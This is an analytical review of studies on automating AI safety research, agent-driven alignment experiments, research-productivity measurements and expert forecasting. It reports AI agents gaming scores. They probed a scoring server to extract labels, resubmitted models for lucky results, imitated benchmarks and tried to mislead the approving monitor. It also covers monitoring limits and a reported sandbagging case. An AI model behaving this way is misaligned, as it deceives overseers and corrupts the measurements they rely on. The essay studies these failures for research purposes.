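The agents' best method also worked on data they had not used to develop it. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical solutions and 0.47 on checking code. The 0.47 was still double the best human-tuned result. Their second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

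Wen and colleagues also tried an agent's method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. In their full report, they identify this method as one with a PGR of 0.78, not the winning method, which had a PGR of 0.97, so Anthropic may never have tested the winning method on a production model. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic also called the method it tested the most effective one.

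The method it did test estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from which answer the strong model already leans towards. On the production data, Sonnet 4's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these leanings badly, because they tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods never transfer, but it shows that an agent's method can depend on unnoticed features of a small experiment, and that a high score there doesn't guarantee any benefit elsewhere.

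### High scores without a solution

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also identified which language model had written each solution and which models were usually right. Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

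None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extreme, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues had also included harder or less familiar test problems, a standard check of whether a method generalises, but the shortcuts worked on those too.

Running code is normally a good way to test it, and it counted as cheating here only because the experiment was meant to represent situations in which nobody can check the answer. The score did not reflect this, so someone who understood the experiment's purpose had to decide which high-scoring methods to disqualify.

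### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical job. The agents, now copies of Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small models to show less of a particular failure, such as deception, sycophancy or privacy violation. Chen and colleagues studied ten failures separately, and the work on each went as follows:

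1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote instructions for reproducing each relevant method.
2. Five other agents worked in parallel. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't change its reasoning to fit them.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model.
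4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The agents then repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

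It combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 5% on a third, the ordinary average is 55%, but the geometric mean is about 32%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore could not do well by solving the easiest benchmark and ignoring the rest.

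Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. Chen and colleagues then chose one leading method for each failure and repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. The chosen methods also reduced misbehaviour in almost all the Petri audits, in which another model generates new situations.

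By design, the unseen benchmarks tested the same mechanism as those used in training. A model that lies under pressure and one that lies because a user told it to may need different fixes, and the deception study tested only the first. Its success is therefore good evidence that the fix works in new situations involving pressure, but not that it makes a model honest in general.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The table gives the average Petri score on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, such as a web page.

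| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement was between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better in the audit than an average one, although the agents spent many more hours finding it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop measuring anything useful beyond a certain score, or that such small models cannot become much safer. They audited only four methods for each failure, too few to tell which explanation is right or whether progress merely slowed.

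The training also made models worse at following instructions. Their scores on this test fell with all ten reported methods, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly harmed a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, this check could miss a drop of about 11 points. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that the methods preserved general capability. They later changed this to "largely preserves" and removed "Reliably" from the title.

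### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

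The agents are cheap as well as fast. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the cost of the processors used for training.

But the researchers had one attempt and could not test anything, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. This matters partly because scores contain random error. If the error were typically 3 points (an invented figure) and all 150 methods were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still look about 8 points better than it was.

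More importantly, the agents could learn from their mistakes. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An idea scores zero if any single benchmark doesn't improve, and one trial run would have revealed the problem.

Anthropic's headline figures for deception also exaggerate the difference between agents and humans. The agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the 20% figure for humans averages all six of their ideas, not just the best ones. Anthropic says the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one.

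The best human idea and the agents' best method for reducing deception also took the same basic approach. Both used the model's own honest answers to train it to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. The agents' method added matched examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything a user said. In this case, the agents probably won by improving a familiar idea rather than finding a better one.

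Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents search for promising methods and people refine them, and do not treat it as a direct comparison either. A fairer test would give human researchers the same 48 hours, processors and scoring program as the agents, or compare their ideas with each agent's first attempt.

### Whether the agents needed human ideas

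Chen and colleagues also ran the search 30 times with one of the human ideas as a starting point and 30 times without, and the two sets reached similar scores. On jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea. The agents explored more kinds of method at first, but that difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final results were no better.

Human expertise may still have helped, because all the agents began with the survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy run without internet access, the best method closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance, but it fits the rest of the evidence. One more expert's idea may have added little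 because the agents could already read what hundreds of experts had written.

That may also be why starting directions helped in the weak-to-strong study but not in this one. The agents in the weak-to-strong study had the code for a few earlier methods, while the agents in this one had detailed instructions for many. When researchers have written extensively about a problem, much of the expertise needed to propose a fix seems to be codified already. The studies can't show how agents would do on a problem with almost no literature.

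### One benchmark is not enough

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure. The negative figure means that the method made the model worse. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also improved scores on the benchmark they worked on, but their methods made almost no difference on average to scores on the others.

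Agents could also raise a jailbreak score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A check for excessive refusal prevented this, but someone had to think of adding it. In another experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring method had a combined score of 48 but failed the refusal check. The best method that passed scored 22. Without the check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful, and their model would have been less useful.

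That experiment also suggests a limit to what more computing power can do. Twelve agents ran for seven days. On a second model, with 72 billion parameters, they found their best acceptable method in less than four days, then submitted another 112 attempts without beating it.

### Training a stronger model

Chen and colleagues ran an early test of whether AI systems can help align more capable successors. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable on a general index. That version had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

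The agent's best set had only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. That comparison is misleading on its own, because the normal training must address many problems besides these ten. The agent also worked directly to improve the score that Chen and colleagues used to compare the models. Still, the result shows that a slightly weaker model can find useful training data for a stronger one when people supply a way to measure success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, which a production model would normally undergo.

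### Monitoring the agents

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 proposed methods. It found 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model so that random variation might raise its score. In ten, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result.

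The true rate could be higher, because the search may have missed cheating that left no clear trace. Opus 4.8 was also checking copies of itself, which may share its blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents usually described what they were doing in their written reasoning. For example, one called resubmission "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An agent that was trying harder to avoid detection would probably not have written that down.

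### Where the expertise goes

Once researchers have good measures of a failure, agents can search for a fix faster and more cheaply than people can, at least until progress plateaus. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may partly make up for a lack of research taste. This seems right for problems like these, where an attempt takes half an hour. If each attempt took a week, five agents working in parallel would need about seven months to make 150 attempts, and choosing the right ones would matter much more. Chen and colleagues expect this difficulty with failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days.

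Much of the remaining expertise goes into building the measures. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses. They checked that the labels were right, that the questions produced the intended behaviour rather than confusion, and that the benchmark differed from the others they were using. They also had to anticipate side effects such as excessive refusal. Models don't yet seem ready to take over this work. They designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

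Agents can reuse this work thousands of times after experts do it once, but in two days they can also produce hundreds of methods that all exploit the same flaw in a measure.

### Turning more of safety into scored tasks

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks of Anthropic writes that in some areas of AI research, people agree that raising a certain number, such as a measure of how efficiently a system runs, is probably progress. He thinks that alignment research lacks such numbers and proposes one for auditing, the search for hidden flaws in a model. Researchers would give AI agents models with hidden flaws that the researchers already know about, and measure how often the agents find them.

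Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objects in the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He argues that physicists after Galileo would have missed most of what came later if they had devoted themselves to improving a number. Marks agrees about bad metrics but thinks this one could become good.

Ngo's argument is strongest for questions that researchers don't yet know how to ask properly. It is weaker for well-understood failures, since the methods in Chen and colleagues' study reduced misbehaviour in audits that weren't used to select those methods. Still, if a score had convinced the single-benchmark teams that they had solved the problem, they would have been better off without it.

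*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes one large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research, which could include finding hidden flaws, resisting jailbreaks and training small models to behave better. Existing benchmarks cover only parts of this work. Researchers could use the results to decide which tasks to delegate to which model, and AI companies might compete for the top score as they already do on tests of general ability.

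Such a benchmark might also reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. frmsaul cites OpenAI's report that it caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. An unexpectedly low score would be a useful warning, but people would have to investigate whether the model was unwilling or unable to do the work. If companies trained their models for the benchmark, its designers would need to keep some tasks secret and add new ones regularly.

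*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a comparable benchmark for AI research in general. About 60 AI researchers contributed to its 45 tasks, which gives some idea of the effort involved. The tasks have hidden tests and are scored by how much of a gap the agent closes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% on average. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Turning a research problem into a scored task therefore does not guarantee that current agents can solve it.

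### Problems that are hard to score

Some safety problems don't have an obvious score. Baig and colleagues give the examples of forecasting the risks of future systems and deciding what a model really believes. Very rare failures are also hard to score. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, an agent that tests a thousand conversations after each change will almost never be able to tell whether the change helped.

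In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) distinguishes two of the difficulties, transfer and validity. Transfer is whether a gain in a small experiment also appears in a large one. Validity is whether the measured gain corresponds to the benefit people want. Agents can get better at transfer by running large experiments and comparing the results with their predictions, although this is expensive. Validity is much harder to practise. In the deception study, the benchmark score still improved when a larger model was trained, but this result could not show how often the model would deceive people in real use.

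Researchers may be able to make some of these problems easier to score. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems. It would learn from past generations, using only what people knew before each release, so researchers could score its predictions against what happened. They also suggest a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Someone would still have to notice the failure first, but agents could start working on it sooner.

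frmsaul also considers it hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Researchers could partly test this by developing a technique on an old model and trying it on newer ones, as Chen and colleagues did with larger ones. Even a long record of success would say little about the first model that could recognise the tests and had a reason to pass them.

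## Studies of how much AI speeds up research work

Anthropic's automated researchers worked on problems that people had prepared. In most safety research, people and models still share the work, so progress depends on how much models increase people's output and whose work they improve.

### What support agents gained from a model

The best evidence that a model can pass on skill nobody wrote down comes from customer support. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant increased issues resolved per hour by about 14%, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that the assistant helped new and less skilled agents the most and did little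 for the most skilled and experienced.

We would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned the better agents' habits and suggested them to everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, describes the evidence as consistent with that explanation. If that explanation is right, the assistant learned those habits without anyone having to ask the best agents what they did. But some of the gain may come simply from finding the right page of a manual faster, which also helps newcomers most.

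Alibaba's assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but the researchers didn't detect a drop in how often customers had to try again. It also seems to have disrupted the work of some top performers.

Support work suits this kind of learning much better than research does. Support agents handle many similar conversations, and the company soon knows which ones ended well, so a model has thousands of good and bad examples to learn from. Safety research offers far fewer examples and much slower feedback. An assistant that brought junior researchers closer to their seniors' level would still be valuable, because the juniors would need less supervision. But nothing in the support study suggests it would improve the seniors' judgment.

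### METR's trials with software developers

METR directly measured AI's effect on experts in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not make them look more productive just by producing longer code.

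Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Companies have since replaced those models several times, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured effect still matters, because most later evidence about research relies on self-reports. These developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, even though they knew the work extremely well and could see when each task was finished.

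METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Negative figures mean AI saved time.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

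METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI speeds up work. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

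*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld many such tasks from the trial, it missed some of the largest gains.

By early 2026, METR thought that newer models were speeding developers up but that this type of trial could no longer measure by how much. METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was that AI had multiplied speed by 3 but value by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR also looked into seven respondents who had reported gains of at least ten times on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both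 had overstated the change.

### Anthropic's evidence about its own staff

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

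Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, the estimate means AI would have to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. When Anthropic released information about Mythos Preview in April, it described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

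A regular test of Anthropic's models shows that they are strong at execution. The model must make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without changing what the code does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

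Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

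These percentages exaggerate the models' ability compared with people, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that a share *d* of all research decisions resemble the first group and the rest resemble the second. A model would then win

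0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of all comparisons. It would win half of them only if researchers went astray about 68% of the time. If they went astray at one decision in ten, it would win about 24%. Such a model could be very useful as a second opinion when a researcher is about to make a mistake, but the researcher would have to recognise that moment without knowing how the session will end.

The low score on the second group is some evidence that the judge did not simply favour suggestions from other Claude models. It could still miss the same problems they do, and it had information only about what happened after the researcher's choice, not what would have happened after the model's. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The rise from 51% to 64% is encouraging, but it concerns the next step in an investigation that someone had already decided to pursue.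 Choosing a proxy for honesty, or deciding to spend a year on a line of research, is a larger decision with slower feedback.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated how much of its research and development work Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for outsiders to track how far AI is building its own successors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal July records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

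By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work and did none of it entirely by itself. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and that person may still make the task's one important decision. The figure measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. It also depends on how well Claude judges its own contribution, although using the same method each time should make the trend more informative than the percentages themselves.

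### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating how much Anthropic's work had accelerated. It examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

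That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

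METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this too. Because METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed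 where redactions mattered, its assessment is considerably better evidence than a company's own statement, though readers still have to trust METR's judgment.

The result also shows how hard it is to apply Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning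 threshold.

A company that progresses twice as fast has probably made its researchers much more than twice as fast. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this estimate as very loose evidence, but Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it is not absurd. Better models come from both more computing power and better methods, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, suggests that the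 figure may now be nearer ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Her calculation depends heavily on how important computing power is.

### Safety research and AI research in general

None of these figures measures safety research separately. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the think tank GovAI and elsewhere write that it is unclear whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, and they recommend that companies track both.

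The closest survey evidence is only a ranking, in which METR's staff, who test AI systems, reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group METR studied. Their work may be harder to speed up, or they may be less able to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR weakly favours a different explanation, that its staff know about its earlier findings and so give more realistic answers.

Gains in safety research will probably be smaller. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, and Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

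Safety research may benefit more from AI in one respect. Anthropic says it usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so a safety team may spend less of its time waiting for computers. If AI makes capabilities researchers four times as fast, and their progress rises with their speed to the power 0.55, a figure the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, then their progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If safety research depends more on labour, with an exponent of 0.8 (an invented figure), the same help would make its progress 3.0 times as fast, but only doubling the researchers' speed would make it 1.7 times as fast. Safety could therefore gain more or less than capabilities, depending on how much AI speeds up each group of researchers and how strongly progress depends on their speed, neither of which anybody has measured well.

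The comparison between speedups in safety and capabilities research matters because safety research has to be ready before the models it concerns. If capabilities progress at twice the old pace and safety at 1.7 times, researchers complete 15% less safety work for each step in capabilities than they used to.

### The parts that don't speed up

Computer scientists use a simple formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a partial improvement helps. Suppose that a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*, so

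total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If the deception study described at the beginning took 100 hours, the researcher might spend 80 of them on coding, running experiments and preparing results, and 20 on choosing the question and the proxy, looking for artefacts and interpreting what happened. If AI made the first part ten times faster, that part would take eight hours and the whole study 28, making the study about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the study could be at most five times as fast.

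| Share of work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

Leike says that taste takes up very little of his team's time, which suggests a high limit on how much AI could speed up the team's work. A 12-fold speed-up like the one Anthropic's staff reported would require AI to help with at least 92% of the work they originally did.

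The formula also shows that codifying judgment becomes more valuable as the other work gets faster. Before AI, a guide that halved the 20 hours of judgment would have reduced the study from 100 hours to 90. Once the other work takes only eight hours, the same guide reduces the study from 28 hours to 18, which is 5.6 times as fast as the original. Making the coding and experiments another ten times faster instead would reduce it to 20.8 hours, or 4.8 times as fast.

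### When review becomes the limit

The speed-up of 3.6 assumes that the experts' work stays at 20 hours, but AI can also add to it. If checking the agents' code and results takes an extra 12 hours, the study takes 40 hours instead of 28, and the speed-up falls to 2.5.

The effect is worse if many researchers depend on one reviewer. Suppose a team produces ten studies a month and a senior researcher spends ten hours reviewing each, which takes all 100 hours they have for review. With AI, the team produces 36 studies, which would take 360 hours to review to the same standard. The senior researcher can review ten properly and leave 26 unread, or spend less than three hours on each. Each junior researcher is 3.6 times as productive, but no more studies are properly reviewed than before.

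Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck as staff produced more of it, and that an automated reviewer now checks proposed changes. In a retrospective analysis, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is useful but leaves most of them to be found by other means.

The company's monitoring of AI agents depends even more on automation. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000. This can work well if the system ranks the transcripts correctly, but people will almost never see a kind of misbehaviour that it consistently ranks low.

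Chan and colleagues describe other ways that automation could make oversight easier or harder. Agents leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and automating routine tasks can free researchers to supervise. But researchers who no longer work directly with the code and data may lose the detailed understanding they need to notice errors. Their reviews could then take as long as before but be worse, and no measure of productivity would show this.

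### When people change what they work on

The bottleneck formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of the tasks that AI has sped up, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the overall speedup.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Running more experiments can partly replace choosing them carefully, as it did for the automated researchers. In such cases, faster coding reduces how much judgment a good result requires, and the formula doesn't account for this.

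Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to allow for this using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Suppose that researchers originally spent half their time coding. If each unit of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, they could never use more than twice as much code, because the other work would hold them back. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that people were partly substituting code for other work. Kwa used a standard economic model that permits this:

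research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The bottleneck formula gives a factor of 1.8 for the same figures. Kwa found that the estimate stayed between about 2.6 and 3.1 under a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work.

The estimate is more sensitive to assumptions about the code itself. AI may write more lines to do the same job, and people may use it to build tools they would not have written by hand. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. He settled on roughly 2.5 but warned that others at METR disagree.

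Low-value work can even make a researcher look faster while they achieve less. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that AI makes easy to build but that matters little to the project. Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week, does 36 hours of ordinary work without AI, and uses AI to build a dashboard in the remaining four. The dashboard would have taken 40 hours by hand, so the week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.9. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of ordinary work, the researcher has produced 38 hours' worth of value in a 40-hour week. This probably partly explains why people in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

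How much AI speeds up safety research depends heavily on how often extra experiments can make up for scarce judgment. A company could investigate this by comparing how much more code its safety and capabilities teams now produce. Both teams use the same models, so wordy code should inflate the two figures by similar amounts. If the safety teams' output had risen much less, that would suggest expert judgment limits their work more than it limits capabilities work, although they might also have had less computing power to run their code.

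## What experts forecast and how well such forecasts have done

Productivity studies describe how research works today, but people who hire, fund or regulate safety researchers have to plan for models that don't exist yet. Many of them rely on the researchers' own forecasts.

### How to ask a group of experts

When experts meet to agree on a number, they often settle on the opinion of whoever spoke first or has the most authority. Structured elicitation is a way to prevent this. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, a facilitator privately asks each expert for an estimate and the reasons for it. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over two or more rounds. The final forecast is usually the median estimate.

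The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion. Each expert studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group sees the estimates without names and discusses why they differ. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates. TASTE used a shorter version, with discussions in pairs.

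Private estimates matter because people who adjust their answers to fit in with their colleagues can be wrong about what those colleagues think. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, within five years, but misjudged what their community expected.

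Discussion can correct misreadings and supply missing facts, and averaging cancels out independent errors. Neither removes a bias that the whole group shares. If every forecast is off by a shared amount *b*, plus an independent error of typical size *s*, then averaging *n* forecasts gives

typical error = √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

Suppose experts share a bias of three years and each also has an independent error of four years (both figures are invented). One expert will typically miss by 5 years, the average of ten experts by 3.3 and the average of a hundred by 3.0. The average of the hundred would also look very reliable, because another hundred experts from the same community would give almost the same answer.

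The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* shows how such a bias could arise. In February 2026, its organisers asked people attending a summit when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median of 59 answers was 2033, and half fell between 2031 and 2036. Commenters pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that the organisers had invited mostly one cluster of the field. One commenter cited a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the middle half of the answers to a somewhat stricter question ran from about 2045 to after 2120. More discussion among the summit's guests would not have added the opinions of people who weren't there.

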